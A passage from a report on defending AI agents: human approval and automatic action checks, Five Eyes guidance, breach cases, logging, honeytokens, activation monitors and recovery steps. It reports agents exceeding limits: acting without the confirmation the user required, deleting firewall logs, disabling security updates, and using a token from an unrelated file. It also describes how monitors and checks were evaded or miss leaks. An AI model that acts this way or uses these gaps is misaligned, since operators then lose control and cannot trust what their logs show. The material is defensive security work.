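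The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, with none of their own files at risk, so developers at work might be more careful. The decline during a session would be harder to explain by the lack of risk. Approval also fails when the request doesn't show the reviewer enough to judge what will happen.

Users behave differently when Claude Code presents a whole plan, rejecting 39% of them. Plans are easier to understand than single commands, and there are fewer of them to review. This supports reserving human approval for a few important decisions, especially irreversible ones. The Five Eyes agencies give deleting critical records, resetting systems and sending data out of the network as examples. They add that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when approval is needed. Yue's instruction to confirm before acting was only a message to the model, so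 nothing stopped the agent when it acted without confirmation.

Anthropic now uses another model to review most actions. This automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment, including 800 that the testers approved, and let through only six that the testers refused. Anthropic also hired Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models with the check on. With the check off, an average of 0.09% of attempts succeeded, so most of the resistance in that test came from the models themselves.

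Willison agrees that the automatic check is better than constant requests, but notes that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He also doubts that any such check could recognise a harmful package when the agent is following a project's own instructions to install it. Johann Rehberger's successful attack on the check supports those doubts. Willison recommends running agents where they have no access to data or tools that could do harm.

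It is less clear how much a command list would help against injected instructions. Both editors in the AIShellJack experiment could run any command without approval, so the results can't be compared with those of a restricted agent.

### The Five Eyes guidance

The Five Eyes agencies recommend stricter limits on agents than most companies apply. They advise organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". They also suggest considering whether a repetitive task needs an agent, or whether it needs to be done at all.

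The guidance groups the dangers into five categories:

- Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than it needs, or when someone steals its identity.
- Design and configuration risks come from a poor set-up, such as a program that checks permissions only when it starts.
- Behaviour risks include agents pursuing a goal in a way nobody intended. An agent told to keep a system running might turn off security updates to avoid restarts.
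- Structural risks come from the connections between agents and tools, which can spread one failure to many systems.
- Accountability risks arise when nobody can work out which agent or decision caused a result.

One of the agencies' hypothetical examples combines several of these. A company gives a purchasing agent access to its finances, email and contracts, and other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent made the changes. Willison's rule would not have prevented this, since the attacker never had to send any data out.

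The categories overlap, and the guidance has no measurements of how well its dozens of recommendations work. Its main advice is to keep agents to low-risk tasks, but many of the recommendations concern high-stakes actions, such as requiring several agents and a person to agree before an action goes ahead. Companies that followed the main advice would not need these. The agencies probably expect many organisations to go beyond it and want them to have some protection when they do.

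The agencies say a company can start an agent with little access and few possible actions, add more as it learns how the agent behaves, and take access away after a failure. Until standards and tests improve, they recommend "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

### What the limits cost

Jamieson O'Reilly, who found the exposed OpenClaw servers, expects companies to adopt agents whatever the security agencies advise. "The robot butlers are useful, they're not going away," Krebs on Security quotes him as writing. He thinks the economics make wide adoption inevitable, so in his view what matters is how quickly security can adapt. Krebs on Security also notes that OpenClaw is most useful when it has complete access to its owner's digital life, which is what the Five Eyes agencies warn against.

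The two positions are less opposed than they look, because companies could use agents widely without giving every agent wide access. A harder objection to answer is that tight limits remove the reason for having an agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* makes this point about Claude Code's earlier default, which was to ask before every command and file change. That was safe, but nobody could give the agent a large task and walk away.

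Anthropic found that, among business customers who adopted the automatic check, people who used it submitted about 25% more proposed code changes than other users did. The figure comes from the company that sells the product, and the people who chose the check may already have been more productive. It also compares two ways of approving actions, so it doesn't measure how a sandbox or a smaller archive would affect productivity.

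The features that OpenAI's Lockdown Mode turns off show what users lose when an agent is restricted. Someone who uses ChatGPT for research would lose live web pages and the deep research tool, while someone who uses it to edit private documents might hardly notice. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, described the setting as "not meant for everyone", according to Willison.

A strict limit may protect a company less than a looser one if it annoys employees so much that they bypass it. Gusto, a payroll company, adopted Anthropic's automatic check because constant permission requests were pushing its engineers to turn off permission checks altogether.

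Some limits probably hinder an agent's work much more than others. An agent that uses three services loses nothing if it can contact only those three, and a separate user account rarely interferes with work inside one project. Keeping strangers' text away from an email agent, however, would make it useless. None of the studies of these defences measured how much work an agent could still finish. Lan and colleagues and Pirch and colleagues recorded only whether attacks worked, and Dingeto and Leeney report false alarms but not the share of tasks completed with their guard switched on. A company can measure this for its own agent by rerunning last month's tasks in a test environment with each limit in place and counting the failures.

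## Detecting a compromise and recovering from it

A company that limits what its agent can read, send and run still has to notice when an attacker gets past those limits. A compromised agent is hard to spot because it logs in with its own valid credentials, through connectors the company approved, at its usual hours. If it normally opens 300 customer records a day and an attacker makes it open 320, the extra 20 are easy to miss.

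Security software often learns what normal activity looks like and raises an alarm when something differs. The Five Eyes guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate warns that such software may not detect an attacker who uses a trusted agent's identity. Agents also behave less consistently than ordinary programs. The same prompt can lead to different actions on different days, so an odd series of tool calls may only mean that the model reached the same answer in a different way.

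### Context AI and Vercel

A company can detect a break-in and still miss some of what the intruder took. In March 2026 Context AI, which makes AI agents, found an intruder in its Amazon cloud environment. It hired the forensic firm CrowdStrike, told the one customer it had identified as affected, and shut down the environment and the consumer product that ran there. That product used OAuth tokens to let agents act in users' other applications. According to Context AI's *Security Update* (2026), the company learned only on 19 April, with information from Vercel, that the intruder had probably stolen some of those tokens.

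At least one employee of Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, had signed up for Context AI with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions, though Vercel itself was not a customer. Vercel (2026) traces the attack from Context AI to the employee's Google account, then to the employee's Vercel account, and finally to environment variables where Vercel's customers kept keys and passwords. The company first identified a limited group of affected customers, then found a few more after searching its logs more widely.

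As in the Salesloft Drift thefts, the attacker used stolen tokens and apparently never directed an agent. Context AI doesn't say when the attacker used the token at Vercel. Shutting down the product would not have cancelled the token anyway, because Google had issued it.

### Records for an investigation

An investigator needs five kinds of record to work out what a compromised agent did:

- The prompts and the content the agent retrieved, which show where the hostile text came from and whether other agents read it too.
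- The tool calls, including what the model put in them.
- The identity behind each action, meaning the account and token the agent used and the person it was working for.
- The data each tool returned. A search query shows what the attacker wanted, but only the results show which passwords the company has to replace.
- The destinations of everything the agent sent.

The Australian Signals Directorate also recommends recording changes to an agent's memory and permissions, and preventing the agent from writing to its own logs. In one of its hypothetical examples, an employee asks an agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. The guidance advises holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it.

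Common services keep only some of these records. The table draws on Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* (about its agent for office work) and *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*, and on documentation from Microsoft and Slack.

| Log | What it holds | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Cowork event export | Tool calls, their timing, the user's email address and whether the user approved each action | No prompt text, responses or tool inputs by default |
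| Claude Enterprise session records (beta) | Transcripts with prompts, responses, tool calls and the user's identity | Omits Claude Code on the web and sessions run through other companies' clouds |
| Claude Platform activity log | Logins and changes to settings | Omits what users and models wrote |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot audit log | User, time, place and references to the files and emails Copilot opened | Covers other companies' AI apps only for an extra charge |
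| Microsoft Copilot Studio audit log | The fact of each conversation and an ID for its transcript | Omits the text, which a separate tool tries to retrieve |
| Slack audit log | Users' actions, with a label on those Slackbot took for them | Omits message content |

With the default Cowork settings, an investigator could see when the agent called a tool but not what it requested. Anthropic exports nothing until an administrator chooses where to send the records. Its Claude Platform log, for developers who build on its models, starts only when Anthropic enables it for a company and can't recover anything earlier. A company therefore has to get these records switched on before an incident. Only someone with a special role can export Slack's list of people's searches, which would help show what an intruder was looking for.

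Leaving text out of logs by default is sensible because employees' prompts can be private and tool inputs can contain passwords. The billing key in the earlier example ended up in a log file this way. A company that records everything should store the records where few people and no agents can read them.

By default, OpenClaw keeps its log in the computer's temporary folder and its transcripts on the same machine. An attacker who can run commands there may be able to change both, and many computers empty the temporary folder when they restart. Records made outside the agent's environment, such as those of a credential broker or network filter, are harder to tamper with and are often the best evidence of where data went.

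### Planted credentials

A honeytoken is a fake credential that a company plants so that using or disclosing it raises an alarm. Nobody has a legitimate reason to log in with it, so a single attempt is strong evidence of an intruder. A company might put one fake cloud key in an old support case and another in a file on the agent's computer. If a thief copied the support cases, searched them for keys and tried each one, the key planted there would trigger an alarm, and the company would know which records the thief had.

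*PHANTOM* (2026), which proposes a way to tailor honeytokens to an organisation, credits the security researcher Lance Spitzner with formalising the concept of honeytokens. Spitzner described four kinds: fake user accounts, files, database records and credentials. The Canarytokens service now supplies ready-made honeytokens, including documents and web addresses that send an alert when someone opens them.

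Honeytokens give no warning of a thief who takes only customer data and never tries a password. An agent can also set one off without an attacker, though the company would probably want to know about that too. The coding agent at PocketOS used a token from an unrelated file to fix a problem, and it might have used a fake one in the same way.

A company can also scan what an agent writes for the fake credential, so it doesn't have to wait for a thief to try it. Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, a workshop study from June, combined this scan with readings of the model's internal activity. They assumed that the model's context held credentials alongside text from an outsider, who could ask for a credential directly, ask for it in code, or extract it a little at a time. The outsider could know that the defences existed, but not which credentials were fake or how sensitive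 the monitors were, and couldn't change the model, its system prompt or the monitors.

The system works in four steps:

1. It adds fake credentials to the text the model reads. It builds them from the character patterns of real ones, because an attacker who can recognise a fake will avoid it.
2. While the model processes the text, a monitor reads its activations, the numbers the model computes internally before it writes anything. The monitor measures how far these are from typical values, which the researchers had taken from 500 harmless prompts. A small classifier then judges whether the model is about to use a credential improperly, and the system can stop it there.
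3. If the model does write an answer, a scan checks it for the fake credentials.
4. A running score adds up small leaks over the conversation.

The activation monitor is useful against encoded secrets because it checks the model's activations before the model writes anything. A text scan may miss a password that the model has rewritten in another format.

Chauhan and Revankar also estimate the chance that the fakes catch an attacker who takes one visible credential at random:

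$$\frac{k}{m+k}(1-\beta)$$

Here $k$ is the number of fake credentials, $m$ is the number of real ones, and $\beta$ is the share of leaked fakes that the scan misses. With two real credentials, eight fakes and a 1% miss rate, the chance of detection is 79%. If a broker keeps all the real credentials out of the context, $m$ is zero and the chance rises to 99%. The formula fails if the attacker can tell which credential is real, for example because a file labels it as the production database password.

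The table gives the main results, for attacks that took a single turn. The false alarm rates come from 1,000 harmless prompts.

| Defence | Attacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Scan for planted credentials alone | 30% | 0% |
| Filter on incoming text | 60% | 15% |
| Activation monitor alone | 88% | 1.5% |
| Full system without the activation monitor | 71% | 0.8% |
| Full system | 94% | 1.8% |

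Most companies could expect 71% at best, because providers of commercial models don't let customers read activations. It is also unclear why that version did so much better than the scan alone. The running score can hardly explain the difference, since it can rise by only about 4 bits per turn and the researchers set the limit at 10 in their test of longer conversations.

That test used 50 invented conversations of 20 turns each. The running score caught 90% of the slow leaks with no false alarms, while a safety filter that checked one turn at a time caught 12%. The leaks it missed came early in conversations that ended before the score reached the limit. An attacker could exploit this by starting new conversations, unless the company carried the score over from one to the next.

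The study leaves out several cases, including a dishonest model provider, an attacker who controls the program around the model, and data that leaves by a hidden route. It also leaves out credentials inside tool calls, which matters a great deal for agents. The agent in the Varonis test emailed its credentials, and the one in the Silent Egress experiment put its secret in a web request. Both actions would normally be tool calls. Chauhan and Revankar call this omission "a severe structural blind spot" and recommend scanning tool calls before they go out. All the models they monitored internally were small and open, with at most about eight billion parameters, so larger models may give different results.

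### How false alarms swamp staff

A false alarm rate of 1.8% sounds low, but an agent may call its model hundreds of times a day. Suppose a company's agents make 20,000 calls a day and five of those belong to an attack. If the full system does as well as it did in the study, it will raise these alarms:

- Real: 5 × 94% = 4.7
- False: 19,995 × 1.8% ≈ 360

Only about one alarm in 78 is real. If each takes ten minutes to check, checking them all takes 61 hours of work a day, or nearly eight people working full time. The number of alarms is about the same on a day with no attack, so staff can learn very little from the count.

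To cut false alarms to two a day, the company would need a false-alarm rate of 0.01%. Alerting on login attempts that use a fake key might achieve that, because so few harmless events could cause one. The study's scan for planted credentials raised no false alarms in 1,000 prompts, but that sample is too small to rule out a rate of around 0.3%, which would mean 60 false alarms a day.

The real workload might be lighter than this, since a single harmless task that runs every hour could cause many of the alarms, and staff could handle those together. The company can also automate the first response. The Australian Signals Directorate suggests automatically restricting an agent's permissions when it does something unexpected. Doing this for every alarm would interrupt hundreds of legitimate calls a day, so it makes more sense to do it when a call sends data out or two separate detectors agree.

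### Why a restart or a new password is not enough

After a restart, the agent loads the same memory, settings and skills, including any instructions the attacker has added, and its scheduled tasks keep running. Restarting also doesn't revoke tokens the attacker has already copied.

Changing a password locks out people who were using the old one, but API keys and many OAuth tokens keep working. Even the old password may work for a while. OpenClaw's *Incident response* guide for operators notes that some changes to its control interface login take effect only after a restart.

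### The order of recovery

OpenClaw tells operators to contain the incident, then replace credentials, then audit what happened. A fuller order, which also draws on the Five Eyes guidance and the experience of companies that attackers have broken into, would be:

1. Stop the agent and save its records.
2. Revoke its tokens at the services that issued them.
3. Replace every other secret it could have read.
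4. Remove altered memory, settings, skills and scheduled tasks.
5. Rebuild the computer if the attacker ran commands.
6. Trace the data and finish notifying the people affected.

The company should stop the agent first, because while it is running it can send out more data and read new credentials as fast as staff issue them. Staff should also disconnect the control interface from the internet and block messages from outsiders. They should copy the logs, transcripts, memory and settings before cleaning up, because the cleanup will destroy evidence.

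The company should revoke all the old tokens at once, before it creates new ones. A case that involved a build system, with no AI agent, shows why. In late February 2026, attackers stole a powerful access token from Trivy, a free security scanner that Aqua Security maintains. The Trivy team replaced its credentials on 1 March but missed some, according to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026). The replacement took a few days, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-33634*, an entry in a public database of software flaws, and during that time the attacker could have used a still-valid token to read the new credentials.

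On 19 March the attacker published a version of Trivy that stole its users' credentials. The team contained it in about three hours, but by 22 March the attacker had regained access and published more such versions. In the Salesloft Drift case, by contrast, Larsen and colleagues report that Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every active token on the same day.

Someone should then try each old token to make sure it fails. Cline adopted this rule after it deleted the wrong token. It also stopped using long-lived tokens to publish its command-line program.

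Besides the tokens the company gave it, the agent may have read other credentials in files, environment variables and old messages. The company should replace these even if nobody seems to have used them, starting with those that open the most valuable systems within the agent's reach. If the company recorded what each of the agent's searches returned, it can replace just the secrets in those results. Otherwise it has to look through everything the agent could search, as Larsen and colleagues advised Drift's customers to do with their records.

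A company that deletes an account should still replace the secrets in it. Vercel told customers to replace exposed keys before deleting their projects, because a stolen key could still give access to their production systems. A company should also clean the agent before giving it the new secrets, because the attacker's instructions may lead it to leak them too.

All this takes longer than people expect. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, suggests asking how long it would take to replace every credential in the company, and when anyone last did it "for real rather than on paper".

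The company can clean the agent by restoring its memory, settings, skills and scheduled tasks from a copy made before the compromise. Saved transcripts help staff choose a copy that is old enough, because the hostile text may have arrived weeks before anyone noticed a problem. Staff should do this work themselves, since an agent asked to check its own memory will read the attacker's instructions again. OpenClaw advises operators to look for recent changes that gave more people or plug-ins access. Staff should also recheck skills before reinstalling them, even those from a well-known marketplace.

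If the attacker ran commands, cleaning the agent's files is not enough, because the attacker could have installed anything the account allowed. The altered version of Trivy left a separate program on some developers' machines, and removing Trivy would not have removed it. Wiping the computer and reinstalling everything is more reliable than looking for every change. If the commands ran only in a container, the company can replace the container and check the folders it shared. If the records don't show whether any commands ran, it is safer to assume they did.

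Tracing the data usually takes longest. Vercel closed its incident on 16 October, about six months after announcing it. People whose passwords were in the stolen data can't wait that long, since they have to replace those passwords themselves. The company should tell them as soon as it knows, even during the earlier steps, and send corrections later. Vercel warned the first group of customers in April and others as it found them.

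The SANS Institute also asks whether a company could prove that nobody had tampered with its files, or only say that it had found no evidence of tampering. Cline could come close to proof because it checked every release from a two-month period against its source code or its records of authorised releases. A company can find out whether its agent forwarded a contract in March only if it was recording the agent's tool calls at the time.
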